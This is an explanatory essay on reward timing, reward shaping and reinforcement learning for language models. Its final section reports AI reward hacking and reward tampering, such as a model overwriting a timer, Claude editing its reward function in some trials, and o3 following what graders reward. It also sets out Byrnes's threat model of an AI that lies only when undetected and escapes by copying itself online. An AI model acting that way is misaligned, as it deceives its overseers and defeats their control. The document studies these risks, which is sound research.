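Most of these experiments compared a reward with no reward. In *It's about time* (2018), Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach varied when the reward came. People who received a bonus while working on a task found the task more interesting and enjoyable than people who received it at the end, and they were more likely to continue after the bonus stopped. In one study, an immediate bonus also raised intrinsic motivation above that of people who got no bonus. Woolley and Fishbach suggest that an immediate reward makes the activity and its goal feel like one thing.

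The simple learner keeps going for a less interesting reason, which is close to habit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 2 is worth 2 if it arrives at once and 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, if it arrives ten steps later. An activity worth 1 in itself therefore reaches a value of 3 with the immediate bonus and about 1.70 with the delayed one. When the bonuses stop, the value of 3 has further to fall, so the learner given the immediate bonus continues for longer. This does not explain why people said they enjoyed the task more, unless they mistook their pleasure at the bonus for pleasure in the work.

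Immediate rewards are also associated with persistence outside the laboratory. In *Immediate Rewards Predict Adherence to Long-Term Goals* (2017), Woolley and Fishbach found that enjoyment predicted whether people were keeping their New Year's resolutions and how long they studied or exercised in a session. Delayed benefits predicted neither, although they were people's main reason for doing these things.

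*Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach, 2025) followed 2,000 American adults for most of a year, though only 577 answered all four surveys. At the start, people rated their resolutions as more useful and important (6.3 out of 7) than enjoyable (5.4). But people who enjoyed their resolution more at one survey reported sticking to it better at the next, while importance did not predict how well they stuck to it. The pattern was the same among 267 people in China, whose resolutions were more often about work and money.

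The researchers measured step counts instead of opinions in 439 people who wanted to walk more. Someone whose enjoyment was one standard deviation above average walked about 1,250 more steps a day. But the step counts covered the two weeks before the survey, so people may have come to enjoy walking because they did a lot of it. The last study avoids this problem by randomly assigning 763 people to read about a barcode-scanning health app as either a fun game or a source of useful information. Over the next day, the people who read about a fun game scanned an average of 11.6 products, compared with 9.2 for the other group.

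In the year-long survey, people who thought their resolution more important at one point did not enjoy it less at the next. Wanting to be healthy apparently doesn't undermine enjoyment of running the way a promised certificate can undermine enjoyment of drawing, perhaps because nobody else sets the conditions.

### Soon is not the same as intrinsic

Woolley and colleagues link intrinsic motivation to immediate benefits and extrinsic motivation to delayed ones. A reward's timing is often related to its purpose, but the two are distinct.

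| | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | a coin for each puzzle solved | a wage at the end of the month |
| Intrinsic | the bell a child rings by pressing a lever | understanding a proof after weeks of work |

The bonus experiments changed the timing of an extrinsic reward and kept its source the same, so they are evidence that timing matters. The resolution surveys cannot separate the effects of timing and source, because they compared enjoyment now with benefits later. Suppose a run brings enjoyment worth 0.5 today and a prize worth 5 in 30 days. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, the prize counts for 5 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.21, so the enjoyment has more influence even though the prize is ten times as large. If the prize came today, it would have far more influence than the enjoyment, and a survey might then find that extrinsic reward kept people running.

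Researchers would have to delay enjoyment to find out whether it has any advantage beyond arriving early. They could give people two versions of the same puzzle, one that shows whether each move was right as soon as it is made and one that shows this only at the end, with no prize for either. If people gave up the second version as readily as they give up work for a distant payment, the advantage of intrinsic reward in the surveys would be mostly due to timing.

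## How should immediate and delayed rewards be combined in artificial agents?

People tend to persist at something when part of the reward comes early, and designers of artificial agents add early rewards for a similar reason. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never reach the end, which leaves it with no reward to learn from. Adding rewards along the way, known as reward shaping, can help it get there. But the agent maximises its total reward, and the added rewards may add up to more than the reward for completing the task.

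### Rewards that cancel out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it rode in circles, because every lap brought more reward.

The kitten in the hallway would do the same if it got 1 for reaching the bowl and a bonus of 0.5 for each step that brought it closer. With γ = 0.9, walking straight from the bedroom to the bowl is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × (0.5 + 1), or about 2.17. Pacing between the bedroom and the hall earns 0.5 on every second step, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. Because pacing is worth more, a kitten that maximises its reward would keep pacing and never reach the bowl.

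Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the ordinary reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potentials be 0 for the bedroom, 1 for the hall and 2 for the kitchen door. The bowl gets 0 because the walk ends there.

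| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Bedroom to hall | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Hall to kitchen door | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Kitchen door to bowl | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

The first two steps bring encouragement, and the last takes it back. Discounted to the start, the additions come to 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−2) = 0. They cancel because each potential enters the sum once when the kitten arrives and once, with a minus sign, when it leaves:

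[γΦ(hall) − Φ(bedroom)] + γ[γΦ(door) − Φ(hall)] + γ²[γΦ(bowl) − Φ(door)] = γ³Φ(bowl) − Φ(bedroom)

Since Φ(bowl) is 0, only −Φ(bedroom) remains, which is the same for every route out of the bedroom, so the best route stays the best. Pacing now earns 0.9 on the way to the hall and −1 on the way back. The −1 is discounted to −0.9, so the loop earns nothing.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. One of their examples is a robot footballer that received reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

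*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that a learner with added potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no such rewards but starts with the potentials included in its value estimates. This matters for the two ways Kakade and Dayan suggest novelty could draw a kitten to a box. A fixed optimistic starting value is a form of potential-based shaping, so it can't change which behaviour is best in the end, but a novelty bonus in the reward can.

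Learning is much faster when the guesses are good and slower when they are bad. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, here 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every correct step then brings a total reward of exactly 0, while a step back from the hall to the bedroom brings 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, so the kitten learns of its mistake immediately. A designer who already knew the true values would have little reason to make the kitten learn them. Ng and colleagues suggest rougher potentials based on the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached.

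### Why curiosity bonuses don't cancel

Each place has a fixed potential, whereas a curiosity bonus depends on the agent's history. With the visit-count formula, the agent earns 1 for its first visit to the hall and 0.71 for its second, and it gives nothing back when it leaves. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly says the theorem does not cover count, curiosity and novelty bonuses, and warns that an uncorrected novelty bonus can lead the agent to favour novelty over finishing the task.

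The review describes several attempts to keep intrinsic rewards from changing an agent's best policy. PBIM converts an intrinsic reward into potential-based form, and GRM widens the class of bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues work out conditions under which some bonuses preserve the best policy for an agent that is still uncertain about its environment.

One repair that could work in principle is to subtract all the bonuses an agent has collected, adjusted for discounting, at the end of each episode. Every complete episode would then have the same bonus total, so the agent would have no lasting reason to prefer novelty. But an agent that could prolong an episode indefinitely could avoid the subtraction.

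The theorem's guarantee covers only the best possible policy, which real agents may not reach because they have limited time and faulty models, so designers don't always need it. In the Boxes experiment, agents with a reward for opening boxes got more food than agents rewarded only for food, even though the food-only reward already made the right policy optimal. Preserving the best policy is most valuable when an agent will train long enough to get near it.

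### Keeping the bonus in its place

A designer who wants to use an ordinary curiosity bonus can reduce its weight, β, over time. In the noisy-screen example, the goal 50 steps away becomes the better choice once β falls below about 0.006. Reducing β works only if the agent has found the goal by then and trains long enough afterwards for its value estimates to adjust to the lower weight.

Another option is to rank task reward above curiosity. The agent might maximise curiosity only among policies that earn at least 95 per cent of the best task reward it knows how to get. It would then never abandon the goal to watch a distracting screen, however large the curiosity bonus. The rule is little help before the first success, because every policy meets the threshold while the best known task reward is zero.

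The designer can also separate the two rewards completely by giving the agent no task reward in a first phase, which is the closest equivalent in engineering to juvenile play. The rewards can't compete, since they never apply at the same time, but the agent also doesn't learn in this phase which skills it will need. Sancaktar and colleagues' robot became better at building or at throwing depending on what it was rewarded for during free play. Linke and colleagues observed that most recent work had treated intrinsic reward as a bonus on a single task and that few researchers had made it the main objective. In their own tests, they judged an agent by its average error over everything it could have predicted. The agent never saw this figure, so it had to rely on the intrinsic reward instead.

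Finally, a computer can search for a good reward. Singh and colleagues did this in 2010 by trying thousands of candidates. In 2020, Zeyu Zheng and colleagues instead trained a neural network to produce the rewards. Over many simulated lifetimes, agents learned from scratch using the network's rewards, and the researchers gradually adjusted the network to increase the task reward earned over a whole lifetime. The resulting rewards encouraged agents to explore first and exploit later, and they also worked for a different kind of agent. The method takes a lot of computation because each improvement to the reward requires simulating agents as they learn.

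### Language models: reward for the final answer

Since 2025, researchers have tried most of these ideas on language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model first learns to predict large amounts of human text, then trains by reinforcement learning, often on maths problems. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a simple program gives it a reward if the answer matches the correct one.

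This is a delayed reward, because the model may write a thousand tokens before the check. A widely used method called GRPO deals with the delay bluntly. It has the model answer the same question several times and scores each attempt against the group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training reinforces any mistakes made on the way to a right answer. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

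Even so, rewarding correct answers works well when those answers are available. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 maths problems. The model's average score on four maths tests rose from 9.2 to 48.2 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from learning to present answers properly, since the model had not previously been trained to follow instructions.

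### Reward for each step

Rewarding the steps of a solution, rather than only the final answer, should give a model more precise feedback on what it did right. Researchers have done this since at least 2022, usually with a second model that judges the steps. That model costs money to train and can be wrong, which is one reason many developers went back to checking only final answers.

The kitten's pacing shows another danger. If each correct step earns 0.1, a model can earn more by adding correct but pointless steps. A potential would prevent this. Suppose the judge's estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer starts at 0.3, rises to 0.5 after the first step and falls to 0.4 after the second. The third step produces the right answer. With no discounting, the three steps earn 0.2, −0.1 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, totaling 0.7. A pointless step that leaves the estimate unchanged earns 0. TD-Gammon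 could credit early backgammon moves in much the same way.

This reward does not change which policy is best as long as the judge stays fixed, even if it judges poorly. The reward may still mislead a model whose training stops early.

### Reward for confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did without correct answers altogether. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being confident. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary of V tokens. The score for that position is

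−average over the vocabulary of log(V × p)

and the reward is the average score over the whole response. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 score about 0.51. The idea is that models tend to be less confident when they lack the relevant knowledge, so training for confidence might lead them to reason more clearly.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems, once with answer rewards and once with confidence alone. The figures are percentages correct.

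| Test | Before training | Answer reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers for maths, and better for programming, which neither model had practised. The programming advantage was smaller in a model from Meta's Llama family. In OLMo-2, a fully open model, the CRUXEval-O score fell from 23.8 to 21.5.

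The method was also fragile. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to add an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. Letting the scorer change along with the model prevented this. Larger models broke down at the start of training until the researchers simplified the instructions, slowed the learning and sampled more answers. A related reward, for low entropy (concentrating probability on a few tokens), made Qwen2.5-1.5B print the same character whatever the question.

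### Why confidence rewards collapse

A follow-up in March 2026 suggests that better tuning will not fix the problem. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own output. Four measured confidence, and the fifth rewarded agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. With majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first performed about as well as a copy trained on correct answers, and sometimes better. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates.

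Their explanation is that these rewards only sharpen preferences the model already has. Suppose a model gives one answer 40 per cent of the time and various others the rest. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, its share grows to 57, 73 and then 84 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

He and colleagues checked this by training the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model just became surer of its first answer. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. Training on a problem that the model got wrong could still help it with others. Training on any of six such problems corrected the same two answers that direct training had corrected, so those two may have been unusually easy to fix.

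The rewards also failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours short responses, because token probabilities multiply. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token response 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but lets a model raise its score by repeating predictable text. Performance declined most slowly with Intuitor's measure and majority voting.

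This makes Intuitor's stability less reassuring. One pass through 7,500 problems, at 128 per update, takes about 59 updates. The models and data differed, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but most of Zhao, Kang and colleagues' runs may have ended before the decline. Experiments by He and colleagues found confidence rewards safer on small sets of problems, where the model changes less. These researchers expect more from rewards that rely on an outside check, such as running a program, which doesn't become less reliable as the model improves.

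### Confidence first, answers second

Zhao, Kang and colleagues also tried using both rewards. Adding them in equal parts did slightly worse than answer rewards alone. Using them one after the other did better.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward, one pass | 63.6 | 83.6 |
| Both at once, one pass | 63.2 | 81.7 |
| Answer reward, two passes | 64.4 | 83.4 |
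| Confidence for one pass, then answers for one | 67.2 | 83.8 |

In the last row, a language model trains first without task reward and then with answer rewards. Zhao, Kang and colleagues suggest that the first pass makes the model's reasoning more coherent, so that answer rewards can select the lines of reasoning that work. But the evidence is thin. The advantage over two passes of answer reward is 2.8 points on MATH500, or 14 of 500 questions, and almost nothing on the school problems.

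A finding by Dai and colleagues gives some independent reason to prefer this order. At the start of answer training, their model was more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but the gap shrank and finally disappeared, which they call calibration collapse. If this is common, a confidence reward would work worst after answer training, when confidence no longer indicates which answers are right. None of these studies tested the reverse order.

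### Reward for novelty

Models rewarded for their answers often settle early on one way of solving problems and stop trying others, which is the opposite of the problem with Intuitor. Dai and colleagues tried to address this by counting visits. They converted each solution into a numerical code and counted how often each code came up, but this didn't help because most solutions landed on the same few codes.

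They therefore rewarded solutions that the model itself found improbable:

B = −average over tokens of log(probability of the token)

Apart from the minus sign, this is one of the confidence rewards that He and colleagues tested. Both can raise accuracy for a while because Dai and colleagues kept theirs under tight control. Their total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ limits its size and ω shrinks during training. Take r = 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with κ = 4 and ω = 1, so that the bonus can't exceed 0.25. Let αB be 0.1 for a familiar solution and 0.6 for an unusual one.

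| | Familiar solution | Unusual solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Wrong answer | −0.90 | −0.75 |

An unusual wrong answer still earns far less than any right one, so being correct matters more than being unusual. The model learns most from the right answers it was least likely to give and is penalized most for the wrong answers it was surest of. This also kept the model's confidence in line with its accuracy.

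The bonus raised the average over the four tests from 48.2 to 50.6. It helped only when it faded.

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Falls along a curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops suddenly | 50.6 |

The cap alone was evidently not enough, and the schedule closest to two separate phases worked best. But the differences are small. Two of the four tests are years of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.5 points on either is less than one extra problem.

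In a second version, Dai and colleagues gave the model several estimates of its expected reward and rewarded it for going where those estimates differed. Using 16 estimates raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6, but using two made almost no difference.

Dai and colleagues compare their method to the curiosity of young children. The comparison is loose, because the first bonus measures how unusual the model's own behaviour is, not how much there is to learn. That bonus is more like the reward that made Singh and colleagues' simulated bird try actions it had neglected.

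### Reward for setting good problems

In all these methods, people supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model instead invented programming problems and solved them. For some problems, the model was given a program and its input and had to find the output. For others, it was given the program and the output and had to find an input that would produce it, or was given examples and had to write the program. Running the code shows whether a problem is valid and whether an answer is right.

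The model gets 1 for solving a problem. For inventing one, it gets 0 if its own attempts all fail or all succeed, and otherwise

1 − share of attempts that succeed

They describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the highest reward for a problem that the model solves only once. But a very hard problem has a low expected reward, because the model usually fails every attempt and the reward is then zero. If the model's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 26 per cent. More attempts would favour harder problems.

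| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

These averages cover coding and maths. The 7B model (about 7 billion adjustable numbers) beat the best comparable model trained on human-made problems by 1.8 points. Most of the gain was in maths, which it had not practised. The larger Qwen models gained more, while the Llama model gained little and did worse than a copy trained on human-made problems. The Llama model also sometimes produced reasoning that the researchers found alarming, and they called for more work on safety.

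Zhao, Wu and colleagues write that the model chooses tasks to maximise its learning progress, but the reward measures difficulty instead. Suppose the model writes a program that scrambles its input beyond recognition and returns 0 or 1. Guessing would succeed half the time, so the reward would stay at about 0.5 even though the model learned nothing, much as with a noisy screen. The system rejects programs that give different outputs when run twice, but this one would pass. He and colleagues' 2026 system, CPMobius, comes closer to rewarding learning progress, because the problem-setting model's reward depends on changes in the other model's performance.

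### Which of these choices does animal play support?

Evidence from animals best supports the general idea of an early practice phase with its own reward. Male rats, for example, need early play to mate normally as adults. This shows that such a phase can work, but it isn't evidence for any particular bonus, such as one for confidence or improbability.

GRPO scores each attempt at a problem relative to other attempts at the same problem. Engineers already had good mathematical reasons to do this, and the finch results also support it. The finches' dopamine signal reflected how each attempt at a syllable compared with the last few. In both cases, what counts as success changes as the learner improves.

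Several other design choices seem to fit animal play, but the evidence is only suggestive. Many animals play most when young, which is consistent with a bonus that fades over time, but they may stop because the disadvantages of play grow or because they have less time. Chimpanzees chose play more often after breakfast, which resembles a rule that puts the task first. But they go back and forth between food and play every day, unlike an agent with a fading bonus. Adults in the monster game who chose activities by their own progress learned more than those who chose activities they were failing at, which weakly favours rewarding progress over rewarding difficulty.

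Intuitor scored slightly lower when both rewards were used at once. The two rewards applied to the same answers and sometimes favoured different ones, which is enough to explain the lower score. The result is not good evidence of the undermining effect, which appears after a reward stops.

Animals and language models differ most clearly in what they already know when they start learning from rewards. A kitten has to find out how balls roll, whereas a language model has been trained on a vast amount of human reasoning before its first reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this earlier training. When they tried it on a Llama model that had not learned to answer in the required format, its accuracy stayed near zero. A model rewarded for its own confidence is therefore more like a student revising without an answer key. "Zero data" in Absolute Zero likewise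 means that the last stage of training used no human-made problems. The model had already learned from human text and code, and people chose the three types of problem.

The delays also differ. A language model gets its reward at the end of an answer and can retry the same question immediately. This is a delayed reward rather than a delayed benefit like those of play. Designers can also restart the same learner, which evolution cannot do with any single animal. He et al. use this ability to train a copy of a model on a confidence reward until the copy collapses. The longer the copy lasts, the more the original tends to gain from training on correct answers.

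## What will agents trained on such rewards come to pursue?

Training makes an agent better at earning reward in the situations it trained in. In other situations, its behavior depends on what it has come to pursue, which may not be the reward or anything the designer wanted. An agent pursues something if it keeps finding ways to reach it when circumstances change. If someone shuts the kitchen door, a kitten that pursues food will look for another way to the bowl, while a kitten that has only learned to turn left in the hall will still turn left toward the closed door.

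### A bad reward and a wrong lesson

Suppose a designer wants a language model to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and rewards it if the program passes three tests. The model can earn the full reward with a program that recognises the three test lists and prints stored answers. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect its progress bonus is an older example, and there too the designer rewarded something easier than the intended task.

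Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the designer rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that received reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward until someone moves the coin, and then the agent may run past it.

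A designer can reduce the first problem by testing more lists, and the second by moving the coin during training. But the agent may have learned to rely on something nobody thought to vary. If the coin is the only red object in the game, an agent that seeks red objects will pass every test until the game includes another red object, such as a door.

### Diet cola

Animals also pursue things that were once correlated with fitness, even when they no longer are. A neutered cat still chases a ball, although it can't reproduce, and people enjoy diet cola, although it has almost no calories. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that selecting agents for high reward won't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness.

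The comparison with diet cola is useful but incomplete. The drinker gets the reward, a sweet taste, so the example shows only a gap between fitness and reward. An artificial agent could also have a gap between its reward and what it pursues. People show this second gap when they pass up a reward for something else. Turner's example is people who avoid drugs they know would be extremely rewarding.

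### Does reward become the goal?

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Given the choice, it would take the reward signal from eating pizza and leave the pizza. He argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent, and his main reason is how the training works. In the simplest methods he has in mind, the training program uses the reward to adjust the agent's network after it has acted:

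change in network = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

If a robot puts rubbish in a bin and receives a reward of 1, training adjusts its network to make that action more likely. A reward of 0 leaves the network unchanged. The reward sets the size of the adjustment, and the network may never represent the reward itself. The adjustment strengthens whatever processing led to the action, which in this case probably concerned rubbish and bins.

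The robot might later discover that a person delivers its reward by pressing a button. It could press the button itself, but training has not strengthened any tendency to pursue button presses. If the robot pursues clean floors and can plan ahead, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward, and some methods are proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs require far more exploration than a real agent could survive. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. People don't try every action either, so they can go through life without trying cocaine, however rewarding it would be.

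His pizza example also weakens his argument somewhat. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He concludes that people do care about reward, usually weakly and alongside other things.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees more fundamentally and, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. A reply in the same discussion explains how even a simple method could produce an agent that calculates how to get reward. Suppose a lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time, but there is a 1 in 500 chance that somebody has just swapped it for one that does so 20 per cent of the time. A failure is four times as likely with the bad lever, so each failure in a row multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After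 four failures, the odds are 256 to 499. After five, they are 1,024 to 499, and the agent should try another lever.

Training could teach an agent to switch after exactly five failures. Its network would then in effect be estimating where the reward is and going there, although the training method contains no such calculation. This is a good objection to the claim that reward only strengthens habits. It is less clear that such an agent would prefer a reward button to the levers, because getting payouts from the levers is also its task.

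Language models weaken Turner's argument in another way. He had assumed that an agent would develop other aims before it learned about reward, much as people come to care about their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward before its first reinforcement learning step. In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws that part of the argument and says that training could strengthen thoughts about reward if the model already has them.

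Training on many kinds of task may make this more likely. *Physics of RL* reaches that conclusion with a mathematical toy model, and a simpler calculation shows why. Suppose training on each kind of task doubles the strength of whatever helped with it. A habit that helps with only one kind doubles in strength once. Reasoning about what earns reward could help with every kind, so after ten kinds it would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as strong, and would overtake the habits even if it started out 500 times weaker. Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022, but pointed out that varied training also strengthens an interest in doing the tasks themselves.

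Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that an agent pursuing it doesn't need to reason about how reward would serve some other goal. The same is true of several related goals, so a model could end up pursuing one of those instead.

### What recent models have done

Turner separates two things that people call reward hacking. One is finding an unintended solution, such as using the stored answers. The other is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. He says nearly all observed cases are of the first kind. In an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, researchers gradually encouraged Claude to change its own reward function, and it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

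Some readers found it less clear what counts as tampering with the reward. One mentioned a model that was told to make a calculation faster and overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Whether this is tampering depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or something the function measures. Another reader thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 pursue "solving the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Such a model might interfere with test code without pursuing the reward signal itself.

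Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to measure what they call reward-seeking, the degree to which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well when good behaviour earns the most reward.

They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while the company's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then set both copies programming tasks and calculated

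grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

If the first copy used comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Since the leaders always want the opposite of what the grader wants, a model that mainly followed the leaders would have a negative gap. This helps rule out the possibility that the articles merely made comprehensions more familiar.

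The gap tended to be larger in versions of o3 saved later in a reinforcement learning run. The gaps stayed small when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders. The method also gave sensible results on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack its rewards, which had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had apparently learned hacking less thoroughly.

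The late version of o3 was also more honest when it believed that graders rewarded honesty. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the job without that tool. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on what it thought earned reward, whereas an early version's behaviour changed little.

This is the best evidence here that training on task rewards can lead a model to pursue the grader's approval. But the o3 results come from one run, before any safety training, and the method can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. It also doesn't test whether the model would tamper with its reward. Still, one example comes close to Turner's definition. When a user asked for a random odd number, a model noticed a stray note about a grader that preferred even ones and answered 4.

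Højmark and colleagues cite several cases in which models reasoned about graders without special prompting, including an evaluation of GPT-5.6 by METR, a group that tests AI models. METR reported on cheating in June 2026 and, in August, on agents' interest in how they were scored. Højmark and colleagues also warn that punishing bad behaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what graders reward, citing Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in training.

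These studies concern rewards for completing tasks, not rewards for novelty, learning progress or empowerment. An agent rewarded for novelty has no human grader to please, but it might still learn what its novelty measure counts as new. Researchers could adapt the o3 experiment by teaching two copies of a model opposite accounts of what the measure counts as new, then checking whether they explore differently.

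### Rewarding what happens inside an agent

In 2025, Byrnes called for a new field of "reward function design". He complained that researchers study at length how an agent can maximise a reward but say very little about which reward it should have. A small change to the reward can greatly change what an agent learns to do. For example, if a designer swaps the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the same learning program will become expert at losing.

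In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes divides rewards into two groups. "Behaviourist" rewards, such as game scores and ratings of a language model's answers, depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Other rewards also depend on what happens inside the agent. His example is curiosity, which depends on what the agent expected.

Byrnes argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually teach a sufficiently capable AI to avoid being caught. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for a lie that goes unnoticed, −1 for a lie that overseers catch, and 0 for honesty. If overseers catch 90 per cent of lies, always lying earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so an AI that can't predict which lies they will catch should learn to be honest. But an AI that can predict this, and lies only when it is safe, earns 0.1 on average. Catching 99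 per cent of lies reduces that to 0.01, which is still more than it would earn by always being honest.

He thinks such an AI would cooperate while it waited for a chance to do serious harm, for instance by copying itself onto the internet and gathering money and power. A powerful copy outside the laboratory could help it pursue almost any goal it had learned.

An obvious reply is to set traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave, and punish the AI whenever it takes one. Byrnes compares such an AI to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open, the prisoner will still walk out, because punishment taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him want to stay. The comparison assumes part of what Byrnes needs to prove, since the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. An AI that starts out honest might never want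 to escape. Byrnes answers that an AI has to break rules sometimes to learn them, and some of those violations will go unpunished.

Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so an AI should learn the simpler version. Byrnes replies that agents already learn exceptions that bring reward. In Pac-Man, they can learn that touching a ghost is bad except when it has turned blue.

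A reader of Byrnes's post proposed starting with a trustworthy person and using each generation of trustworthy AI to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid objection and revised the passage. He still thinks that even good AI overseers will miss something, so the AI in training will learn that undetected violations are rewarded.

He also concedes that today's language models differ from the AI he fears. Most of their ability comes from learning to predict human text, which gives them many ordinary human ways of behaving before they receive any reward. He expects this protection to weaken if companies rely more on reinforcement learning. The o3 results fit that expectation, but following a grader's preferences in a coding test is very different from planning an escape.

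A reward that depends on internal states is not necessarily safer. Byrnes says that curiosity makes the problem harder, presumably because it adds a goal unrelated to what people want. Confidence rewards depend on a model's internal probabilities, and in He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy eventually fell while these rewards kept rising.

### Sympathy and pride

Byrnes hopes for a reward that depends on an agent's thoughts in a more useful way, and he looks to human social drives as a model. He suggests that older parts of the brain detect some of the thoughts in the learning parts and base rewards on them. Someone could then feel bad about hurting a friend even if nobody will ever find out.

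In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two such rewards. "Sympathy Reward" comes from thinking a friend is happy, and turns negative if the friend seems to be suffering. "Approval Reward" comes from thinking someone we like or admire thinks well of us. He believes people can get a little of it just by imagining that person's reaction, which gives them a reason to behave well when they are alone.

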